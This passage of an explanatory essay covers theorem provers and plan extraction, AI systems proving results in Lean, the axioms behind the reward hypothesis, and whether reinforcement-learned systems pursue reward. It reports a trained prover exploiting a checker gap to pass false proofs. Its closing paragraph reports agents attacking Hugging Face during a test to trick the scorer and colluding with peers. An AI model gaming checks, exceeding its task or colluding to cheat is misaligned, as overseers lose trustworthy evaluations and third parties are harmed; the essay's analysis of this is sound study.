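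This selection rule is one of the orderings in a prover. Programs such as E and Vampire usually select a mix of short and old clauses, because the proof might depend on a clause that would otherwise never be selected. Another ordering applies to terms, the expressions that name things. Given the equation x + 0 = x, the program replaces x + 0 with x and never the reverse, so that it simplifies formulas instead of rewriting them back and forth. Such an ordering can leave some pairs of terms unranked. It can't rank x + y above y + x, because swapping the variables would reverse the order, so the program must be able to use the equation x + y = y + x in both directions. No utility function could represent an ordering with unranked pairs like these, but they don't harm the prover.

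Both orderings rank pieces of the search. The program would take exactly the same steps if "arrives" meant that the vase breaks.

### Reading a plan off a proof

The refutation shows that the parcel arrives, but it doesn't specify which corridor to take, so a robot couldn't act on it. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) showed how to get a plan out of a proof. Green's program, QA3, treats each action as a function from one state to the next. The user asks QA3 to prove that a state exists in which the parcel has been delivered, instead of ordering the robot to deliver it.

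Let go(s) be the state that results when the delivery robot drives from the dock to the storeroom in state s. Let short(s) and long(s) be the states that result when it carries the parcel down the short and long corridors. The initial state is s₀.

1. robot(dock, s₀)
2. parcel(storeroom, s₀)
3. robot(dock, s) → robot(storeroom, go(s))
4. parcel(storeroom, s) → parcel(storeroom, go(s))
5. robot(storeroom, s) and parcel(storeroom, s) → parcel(office, short(s))
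6. robot(storeroom, s) and parcel(storeroom, s) → parcel(office, long(s))

The question is whether there is an s for which parcel(office, s) holds. QA3 negates it and attaches an extra "answer literal", which records what the program has substituted for s so far:

7. ¬parcel(office, s) ∨ ANSWER(s)
8. ¬robot(storeroom, s) ∨ ¬parcel(storeroom, s) ∨ ANSWER(short(s)) (from 7 and 5)
9. ¬robot(dock, s) ∨ ¬parcel(storeroom, go(s)) ∨ ANSWER(short(go(s))) (from 8 and 3)
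10. ¬robot(dock, s) ∨ ¬parcel(storeroom, s) ∨ ANSWER(short(go(s))) (from 9 and 4)
11. ¬parcel(storeroom, s₀) ∨ ANSWER(short(go(s₀))) (from 10 and 1)
12. ANSWER(short(go(s₀))) (from 11 and 2)

Only the answer is left, so the proof is finished. The term short(go(s₀)), read from the inside out, is a plan to drive to the storeroom and then take the short corridor. STRIPS later removed the need for statements like Axiom 4, which keeps the parcel in place while the robot drives.

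If the program had combined clause 7 with axiom 6 instead of axiom 5, the plan would have used the long corridor. Green notes that the proof strategy determines the order of the steps, but that the answers are correct under any strategy. He was "not insisting on finding a particular sequence of actions, but any sequence" that leads to the required kind of state.

The search orderings can therefore affect which route the robot takes. If the designers split the long corridor into three legs, each with its own action, the clauses for that route would be longer, and a prover that picks short clauses would tend to find the short-corridor plan first. It would do this whether the vase was priceless or already broken, because neither fact changes the length of a clause. An observer who inferred from the robot's route that the program cared more about time than about vases would be wrong.

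To protect the vase, the designers have to change the theorem. They can ask for a state in which the parcel is in the office and the vase is intact, and add axioms stating that the vase starts intact and that the actions *go* and *long* leave it intact. No axiom guarantees this for *short*, so every proof now gives a plan that uses the long corridor. If they also require prompt delivery, no proof exists and the robot stays at its dock, as it did with the planner. QA3 may first search until its time runs out.

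Green's method could handle some uncertainty. In one of his examples, an action takes a robot from a to either b or c, and the action needed to reach the goal from b differs from the one needed from c. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer is one sequence of actions or the other, with no way to choose between them. With axioms for a conditional operation, the answer becomes a usable plan: the robot checks where it is, then takes the appropriate action. But the plan has to work in every case, so this method can't weigh a small chance of breaking the vase against a delay.

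A theorem prover's search depends heavily on how its designers write the axioms. QA3 solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three discs using 13 axioms. It generated 98 clauses, discarded 73 as redundant, and found a seven-move solution, the shortest possible, although the question didn't require a short one. Many other ways of writing the same puzzle led to no solution.

### Learning which step to try

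For decades programmers hand-wrote the rules that theorem provers used to choose their next step. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning how to choose its steps. It works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small piece of code called the kernel checks every proof.

A proof in Lean starts with one open goal, the statement to prove. A tactic is a command that either closes a goal or replaces it with others. For example, a proof that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0 can use one tactic to split the goal into four, depending on whether each number is zero. The proof is complete once all four are closed.

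*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a smaller, open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. It treats proving as a reinforcement-learning task in which the state is the list of open goals, an action is a tactic, and Lean computes the resulting goals. A completed proof earns a reward of −d, where d is its depth, the number of steps on its longest branch. A proof of depth 3 earns a higher reward (−3) than one of depth 5 (−5), so training favours shallower proofs.

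A neural network guides the search by suggesting tactics for a goal (as the "actor") and estimating how many levels of proof remain below it (as the "critic"). The search repeatedly picks a promising goal, tries the suggested tactics in Lean, discards those that fail, and updates its estimates for the goals above it in the tree. Successful proofs become training data for the network.

AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language, and the full training set contained 80 million formal problems. When AlphaProof is given a hard new problem, it generates variants of it and trains on them before and during further attempts. Solving an easier variant may provide a step needed to prove the original.

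Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of that year's six Olympiad problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. The programs took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

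### From competition problems to open ones

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points on the 2025 problems in a test the company ran itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that the general-purpose reasoning model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool. Systems that use Lean also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

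*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an agent that settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A much simpler agent, which alternates between a language model writing proofs and Lean checking them, settled the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. A model that proposes good proofs can therefore do without much of AlphaProof's elaborate search, as long as something checks its work.

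In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI says they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computation at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Until others can use the model, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland would treat as unverified any claim that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

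Fewer than half the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the code doesn't always prove what a reader might expect. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't even state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found a difference between the Lean proof and the accompanying paper's argument in the company's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

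The largest result so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement that experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. One of these, written in another programming language, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's log of his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

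### What reward changes in a prover

Checking a proof still means checking that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, as it did in 1969. The component that proposes the steps has changed. A resolution prover picks the shortest clause because a programmer wrote that rule, whereas NanoProof tries a tactic because training has adjusted a billion parameters to favor proofs that earned more reward.

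QA3 accepted any proof, but a reward of −d also ranks all finished proofs, with ties at equal depth. This ordering is complete, though it covers only proofs. If someone used such a prover for the delivery, with the long corridor split into three legs, training would favour the shallower proof and so the short corridor. The vase would still not affect the choice unless the theorem included it.

Training can also make a prover good at finding gaps in the checking. Kripner and Straka used an interface to Lean that originally didn't pass each step to the kernel. On a standard set of test problems, their prover found 12 false proofs that this interface accepted. They print one example, which Lean rejected when they submitted it as ordinary code. They fixed the interface, and they also check every finished proof separately. An untrained search could have found the same gap, but a trained prover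 learns from whatever the checker accepts. If the gap stays open, false proofs that exploit it become training data, and the prover produces more of them.

A search that tries many tactics and keeps those that pass will find the gap without representing either the reward or the truth of the theorem as a goal. The evidence therefore doesn't require us to describe the program as wanting the reward and not caring about mathematics.

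### Halting when a proof appears, and wanting one

An agent that wanted a theorem proved would choose among all its available actions by how much each one improved the chance of a proof, including actions unrelated to logic, such as getting a faster computer or preventing someone from switching off its current one. A resolution prover makes no such comparison. Its only actions are inferences, and it stops at the time limit without comparing stopping with continuing. If an engineer added axioms about the computer, for instance that more memory would speed up the search, the program might derive theorems about memory, but it wouldn't acquire more, because it would still only make inferences.

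Another reason the description "wants the theorem proved" fits AlphaProof's training badly is that the system tries both to prove and to disprove the statements it receives, and learns from success either way. Xena gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero. A system that searches in both directions can disprove it by setting all three numbers to zero, which counts as a success.

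An observer can accurately say that a prover behaves as if it preferred histories in which a proof appears, but this adds nothing to the statement that the program halts when it finds one. It gives no reason to expect the program to protect its power supply. For a narrow prover like NanoProof, the explicit scores that guide the search are estimates of proof depth and apply only to goals in Lean.

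This argument depends on how little such a prover can do, and it weakens when a general-purpose language model proposes the steps. An agent that writes millions of lines of code, runs programs and manages files can do more than make inferences. Lean's users already take precautions for this reason. The Xena post describes an independent look, requested by Anthropic, at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The reviewer ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers of the Riemann proof worked on an inert export, a version that can't run as a program. These precautions guard against what the code might do, whatever the system that wrote it was trying to achieve.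 A valid proof rules out an error in the mathematics, but it is no evidence about the aims, if any, of the system that found it.

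## Which preferences can a reward signal express?

NanoProof's reward turned a pass-or-fail test into a ranking of all finished proofs. Any reward function similarly ranks the things a system might do. In 2004, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. If he is right, designers lose nothing by writing a goal as a reward. Researchers have since worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold, and completeness is one of them.

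### From rewards to a complete ranking

The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Of any two trajectories, one has the higher return or they tie. The value of a policy is its expected return, so any two policies are comparable too. The reward function ranks every pair, including pairs that its designers never thought about.

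Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points for delivering the parcel and loses 1 for each step, without discounting (γ = 1). The long corridor takes 6 steps, for a return of 4. The short one takes 2 steps, for a return of 8, but the robot always breaks the vase there. The robot takes the short corridor because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A penalty of 5 for breaking the vase lowers the short corridor's return to 3, so the robot switches to the long one.

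With the penalty, the returns are 8 for D (prompt, vase intact), 4 for L (late, vase intact), 3 for V (prompt, vase broken) and 0 for N, a robot that never leaves its dock. These returns rank the outcomes as the designers do, but they don't reproduce the designers' attitude to risk. If the vase breaks with probability q, the short corridor has an expected return of 8 − 5q. This is more than the 4 for L whenever q is below 0.8, so the robot takes the short corridor. The expected-utility maximiser in the first section switched at 0.4. To match it, the designers could give 22 points for delivery, −1 per step and −10 for breaking the vase. The returns are then 20, 16, 10 and 0, exactly twenty times the original utilities.

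The discount factor γ also affects the ranking. With the same rewards of 10, −1 and −5 but γ set to 0.9, the long corridor's return drops to about 1.2, because the delivery comes only at the sixth step. The short corridor's return is 2.6 if the vase breaks on the second step, so the robot breaks the vase again. A designer who chooses γ only to make training easier also changes how much delay the robot will accept to avoid breaking the vase.

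### What adding up rewards assumes

If a goal is a single desired policy, with one definite action for each state, some reward can always express it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, construct one that gives +1 for the action that the policy would take and −1 for any other. But this reward penalizes a mistake that wastes a minute as much as one that breaks a vase. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that training often fails to find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. They therefore ask whether a reward can reproduce a whole ordering of policies.

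The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to whole trajectories, guarantee a utility for each trajectory, which could depend on any combination of its steps. A standard reward function is Markov, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Preferences must satisfy conditions beyond these axioms before a sum of such rewards can represent them.

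Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first add an axiom called memorylessness. Let X and Y be lotteries over what happens from some state onwards, let τ be a trajectory that leads to that state, and write τ·X for τ followed by X. Then

τ·X ≽ τ·Y if and only if X ≽ Y.

What the robot has already done makes no difference to which future is better. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the original four if and only if the utility has the form

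u(t·X) = r(t) + m(t)·u(X),

where t is a single transition, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The proof uses the uniqueness of utility functions. By memorylessness, u(X) and u(t·X) represent the same preferences over futures, so one must equal the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. Those constants are m(t) and r(t).

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for dropping the parcel, and a drop also halves the value of delivering it, from 10 points to 5 (ignoring step penalties). After a drop, delivering the parcel is still better than not delivering it, so these preferences are memoryless. But if the state doesn't record the drop, a plain sum of rewards can't express them, because it adds the same amount for delivery whether or not the robot dropped the parcel.

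To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. For any trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that lead to the same state, any lotteries Z and W, and any probability p,

p(τ₁·X) + (1−p)Z ≽ p(τ₁·Y) + (1−p)W

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Under this axiom the past can't change how strongly the agent prefers X to Y, measured against the difference between Z and W. The dropped parcel violates it. Without a drop, delivery is worth giving up 7 points in an equally likely alternative, but after a drop it isn't. With additivity, every multiplier equals 1 and the utility is the sum of the rewards.

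Under a still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, only the starting and final states matter. The utility of a trajectory is then φ(end) − φ(start), where φ assigns one number to each state. This suits chess, where only the result counts, but not figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

### The five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, bring these cases together. They take goals to be preferences over probability distributions on finite histories of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, beyond some length, the histories it produces are always at least as good. They keep completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Each transition t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all X and Y,

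[1/(1+γ(t))]·(t·X) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]·Y ~ [1/(1+γ(t))]·(t·Y) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]·X.

In terms of utilities, this reduces to

u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t)·[u(X) − u(Y)].

Putting t first multiplies every difference between futures by γ(t), which can shrink the difference but can't enlarge or reverse it. The drop has γ(t) = ½, so each gamble has probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓. The first gives a ⅔ chance of "drop, then deliver", worth 4, and a ⅓ chance of non-delivery without a drop, worth 0. The second gives a ⅔ chance of "drop, then fail", worth −1, and a ⅓ chance of delivery without a drop, worth 10. Both average 8/3, as the axiom requires.

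Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ satisfy u(t·X) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(X), where the empty history has utility 0. An efficient algorithm can construct the reward and discount from the preferences. The discount is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's multiplier capped at 1, and additivity is the case where it equals 1 everywhere.

If the discount can vary between transitions, one theorem covers several kinds of task. A discount of 1 throughout gives undiscounted totals or long-run averages, a constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a 0 ends an episode by cancelling all later rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that a varying discount also gives designers more freedom than standard reinforcement learning,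 which uses one constant. The preferences about dropped parcels satisfy all five axioms, but no Markov reward with a constant discount represents them unless the state records the drop.

So, on this reading of "goal", the hypothesis is true of all and only the goals that satisfy the five axioms. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats that reading as one of several and calls for research on others. It also argues that rewards have historically been used more for their computational convenience than for what they can express.

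### A ranking that no reward produces

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from tasks and asked whether a suitable reward exists. They considered three ways in which a designer might specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- a partial ordering of policies, which can leave some pairs out
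- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, for example to prefer reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty

For each type, they found an environment and a task that no Markov reward function can express. One of their cases has a short proof. Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip every morning and one every evening, whatever it did before. On each trip it takes the short corridor (a) or the long one (b). The designers want to spread the wear on the floors, so they rank the policies (a,b) and (b,a) above (a,a) and (b,b), where the first letter is the morning choice. The state includes only the time of day.

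Let w₁ and w₂ be the total discounted weights of the morning and evening trips. They are the same for every policy, because the robot makes both trips every day regardless. The value of a policy (x,y) is

J(x,y) = w₁·R(morning, x) + w₂·R(evening, y).

Adding the values of the two alternating policies gives

J(a,b) + J(b,a) = w₁·[R(morning, a) + R(morning, b)] + w₂·[R(evening, a) + R(evening, b)].

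The sum J(a,a) + J(b,b) contains the same four terms, so the two pairs have equal total value. If both alternating policies ranked above both of the others, their total would be larger. Therefore, no reward function can produce the designers' ranking.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. If the agent takes the short corridor in the morning, the long one is better in the evening, and vice versa. The morning's choice therefore reverses the evening preference, and no discount can reverse a preference. In another of Abel and colleagues' cases, the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the outset, because both policies produce the same histories.

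A reward signal can express some additional tasks under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Suppose the designers object only to (b,b). If the other three policies must have equal value, the equation implies that (b,b) has that value too. Under the looser standard, the designers can rank (b,b) last by giving a higher reward for a than for b on both trips.

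Tasks that no reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the proportion without a match rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. A linear program can find a matching reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time, but it needs a complete description of the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two buildings but no single reward that works in both.

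Even where a reward matching a partial ordering exists, it fills any gaps in that ordering, as PDDL3's penalties did. It gives L and V each a numerical return, so either one ranks above the other or they tie.

### What it costs to add memory

Recording the morning's choice in the state is an easy fix for the alternating robot. "Evening" becomes two states, "evening after short" and "evening after long", and the robot earns 1 point for taking a different corridor in the evening and 0 for taking the same one. Both alternating policies now earn a point a day, and the others earn nothing. The proof no longer applies, because the morning's choice determines which evening state the robot visits. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up by Abel's group that resolves the case this way.

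The same remedy works for any preferences over histories that satisfy the first four axioms. If h is the history so far, the designers can set the reward for the next transition t to the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h). The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating them requires a complete memory of the past, which may be more than any real agent or observer can manage. If the robot has to remember its last ten trips, it must learn what to do for each of 1,024 possible records, and for thirty trips there are more than a billion.

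A reward machine limits how much of the past has to be stored. It is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them, and the rewards depend on which state is active. To make the robot alternate, the machine only has to store the last trip. But the designers have to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

Adding memory also makes the reward hypothesis a weaker claim. If the state can contain the entire history, saying that a reward can express a goal means only that the goal satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Memory fixes only violations of the fifth axiom, so it can't complete incomplete preferences or restore continuity or independence.

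### Several objectives, risk and missed options

Designers often have several objectives, each with its own reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards also reproduces it. They compare this result with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

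Many reasonable rules are not weighted sums. If the robot serves two offices, its designers might judge a policy by how well it serves the worse-off office. Serving only one office gives that office 4 points and the other 0. Tossing a coin to decide which office to serve gives each an expected 2 points. The coin toss is best by the designers' rule, because the worse-off office expects 2 points instead of 0. With a weighted sum, the coin toss scores the average of the other two policies, so it can't beat both.

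Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, the same limit applies to a strict priority order, such as one that compares speed only between policies that are equally safe for the vase. An absolute constraint of this kind violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for problems with such priorities.

The limit applies to constraints on averages too. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day and should be as fast as possible while breaking a vase on at most 10 per cent of days. It breaks a vase on 20 per cent of trips through the short corridor and never in the long one, so the long corridor ranks higher. Now suppose a coin toss each day decides whether the robot stays in for maintenance. Using the short corridor then breaks a vase on only 10 per cent of days, which is allowed, and the short corridor ranks higher because it is faster. Mixing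 each corridor with the same third option, maintenance, has reversed their order, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a different example.

One way to handle several objectives is to require only a minimum score on each. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can pick it out in this way. For the alternating robot, one reward could count short trips and the other long trips, with a minimum of one each per day, so that only the alternating policies pass. As with a planner's goal formula, the test separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones without ranking them further.

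Risk aversion can conflict with the axioms in two ways. A designer might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. If the designer's utility is the square root of the return, the sure option scores about 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. This preference satisfies the first four axioms, but Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can express a curved function of the return. The designer can get around this by recording the running total in the state and rewarding each increase in its square root. That doesn't help with the Allais preferences in the first section, which violate independence.

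Randomness in an agent's own choices raises a related problem. Many training methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its choices. If the corridors are worth 4 and 3 points, a standard formula makes the robot take the better one about 73 per cent of the time. Preferring that mixture to always taking the better corridor violates independence, which implies that a mixture can't be better than both of its parts. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids the conflict by applying independence only to chance in the environment, and still derives a reward and a variable discount from the axioms.

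Modal tasks depend on both what the agent did and what it could have done. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. Suppose a robot makes the same delivery in two buildings, but in one of them a door locks behind it and it can't get back, so it violates the instruction only there. A reward function that depends only on the robot's moves gives both deliveries the same total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can't express most modal tasks.

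### Other languages for goals

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether one method can express every ranking of policies that the other can. They found no method that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise. Linear temporal logic, for example, scores a policy by the probability that a formula about the whole trajectory is true. It can express many goals that are awkward to write as rewards, but when nothing is random it can't put three policies in strict order, because each policy makes the formula either true or false. Long-run average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only early on, such as a vase broken in the first week.

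Subramani and colleagues count something as an objective only if it ranks every pair of policies, so all 17 methods do. Skalse and Abate also define a multi-objective rule as one that yields a total ordering. Most of this research is therefore about which complete orderings a designer can write down, and giving up the single reward doesn't by itself make the ordering incomplete.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to completeness. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, and it isn't obvious how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A designer who writes a reward function has to reject such views, at least for the task at hand. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would keep reward, but they ask researchers to know what it excludes and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

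Designers can't keep the gap between L and V by giving both the same return, because shortening the long corridor by one step would break a tie but not a gap. Methods that learn a reward from people's judgements also fill gaps. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) assumes a weighted sum of terms and narrows down the weights by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. This leaves a region of weights that fit every answer. Two sets of weights in that region can rank a pair of trajectories differently if nobody was asked about that pair, so whoever picks one set for training also decides how such pairs are ranked.

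Designers can leave some options unranked by using several rewards without combining them. One branch of multi-objective learning looks for the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one reward without doing worse on another. With one reward for speed and one for keeping the vase intact, both corridors are on the front, but a slow route that also breaks the vase is not. This ordering is incomplete because it doesn't rank the two corridors against each other, so the robot still needs a person or a further rule to choose between them.

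In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single-number reward is not enough to develop artificial general intelligence or to align it with human aims. *Three Dogmas* doesn't directly contradict Silver's claim, because it concerns which goals a reward can encode, while Silver's claim concerns which abilities an agent can develop by maximising reward. With 10 points for delivery and −1 per step, the delivery robot could become an excellent navigator, but its reward would still leave out the vase. Even if a reward expressed everything the designers wanted, the trained robot might not adopt it as its own aim.

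## Do systems trained by reinforcement learning come to hold preferences of their own?

The reward function is used in training, and the delivery robot can start work without it. The reward ranks every pair of trajectories, but the trained robot has only its learned parameters. Whether those parameters also contain a ranking, and whether it matches the reward's, depends partly on the training method.

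### Three robots, one reward

This example uses the previous section's undiscounted reward: 10 points for delivery, −1 per step and −5 for breaking the vase. The return is 4 for the long corridor and 3 for the short one, where the robot always breaks the vase.

In Q-learning, the robot keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward if the robot takes that action and then always takes the action with the highest entry. In this example, the choice of corridor is a single action, both entries start at 0, and each trip moves the entry for the corridor taken halfway towards the actual return. The long corridor's entry goes to 2, 3 and 3.5, approaching 4, and the short corridor's entry goes to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, approaching 3. Once training stops, the robot looks up the entries for its current state and takes the action with the highest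 entry.

This robot has an explicit ranking, which is complete for the actions in any one state. But it ranks actions, not outcomes, and no entry stands for a broken vase. The 3 for the short corridor combines the chance of breakage with how bad it would be, while the expected-utility maximiser in the first section stores the two separately. Suppose a cleaner removes the vase and the robot's state doesn't record this. The short corridor would now return 8, but its entry stays at 3 until the robot tries that corridor again, which it never will if it always takes the action with the highest entry.

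Policy-gradient training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Let a single parameter θ set the robot's chance of taking the long corridor:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

After each trip, the training procedure changes θ by

α × (G − b) × s,

where α is the step size, G is the return and b is a baseline, here the average return of 3.5. The last factor, s, is the slope of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. It equals 1 − p after a long trip and −p after a short one.

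θ starts at 0, so p is 0.5, and α is 1. A long trip returns 4, which is 0.5 above the baseline, so θ rises by 0.5 × 0.5 to 0.25 and p rises to 0.56. A short trip then returns 3, which is 0.5 below the baseline. θ changes by (−0.5) × (−0.56) = 0.28, so it rises to 0.53 and p rises to 0.63, making the long corridor more likely again.

The returns 4 and 3 changed θ, but θ doesn't record them. If a delivery had earned 110 points instead of 10, the returns would have been 104 and 103, the baseline 103.5, and every update the same, so nobody could work out from θ what a delivery was worth. With more training θ might reach 3, which gives a 95 per cent chance of taking the long corridor, or 6, which gives 99.8 per cent, while the difference between the returns stays at 1. This robot stores a disposition to take one corridor more often than the other. An observer can describe that disposition as a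 preference, but the program never looks up a ranking.

Many policy-gradient methods also train a critic, a second network that estimates returns and supplies the baseline. The robot doesn't need the critic to act, so engineers can delete it after training.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents Q-learning and policy gradients as ways to solve the same class of optimisation problems. The two robots show that solutions to the same problem can store different information.

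A third robot searches before it acts. It has a model that predicts what each action leads to, and a learned value function that estimates the reward still to come from any state. Looking one step ahead, it predicts a reward of −1 in either corridor. Its value function gives 4 for the rest of the short route and 5 for the rest of the long one. The totals are 3 and 4, so it takes the long corridor. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess and Go program, combines search and learned values in a similar way. Such a program explicitly ranks the states its search reaches by predicted reward. If the cleaner removes the vase and the robot's model includes this change, the robot can work out that the short corridor now gives a total reward of 8 without driving down it.

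### Is reward what a trained system pursues?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods. He counts an agent as a "reward optimiser" if it reliably chooses to get the reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a supervisor rewards the delivery robot by pressing a button in the storeroom. In a large network, each press strengthens whatever computations led to the delivery, such as those that recognise parcels and steer through doorways. Turner asks why the robot would press the button itself if the network later learned that the button produces reward. It might do so if predictions of reward had driven its earlier decisions, because training would have strengthened those predictions. But if representations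 of parcels and doorways had driven those decisions, training would have strengthened those representations instead. A robot that aims at deliveries also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of delivering parcels.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training does not necessarily produce systems that seek reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly pursue other things. Selection for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the office. He also rejects appeals to the theorems on which reinforcement learning rests, because they guarantee an optimal policy only if the agent explores every option, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

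Turner also argues that reward is a schedule of reinforcement, which shapes the network, rather than a utility function, which measures how good each outcome is. The calculation with θ supports this, since quite different rewards for delivery produced the same robot.

Critics object that policy-gradient training is only one kind of reinforcement learning. A robot that plans by maximising predicted reward, as the searching robot does, has reward as its target in a straightforward sense. But the training method doesn't determine whether a system pursues reward. A policy-gradient network could learn to plan for reward internally, and a system that searches could end up pursuing something else.

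The opposing case, that systems learn to pursue reward itself, is stronger for systems trained on many tasks. Working out what the scorer checks and satisfying it earns reward on every task, whereas a habit of looking for parcels earns it only on deliveries. Whenever a proxy and the reward diverge during training, a system that tracks the reward scores higher, so the updates reinforce tracking it. Turner accepts that a broad curriculum could reinforce computations about reward, but he notes that it selects just as strongly for systems that value the rewarded activities themselves.

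Turner has conceded more about language models. They learn about rewards and grading from text before reinforcement learning starts, so the relevant computations already exist and training can strengthen them. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood this when he made the original argument.

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's language models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than stealing the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

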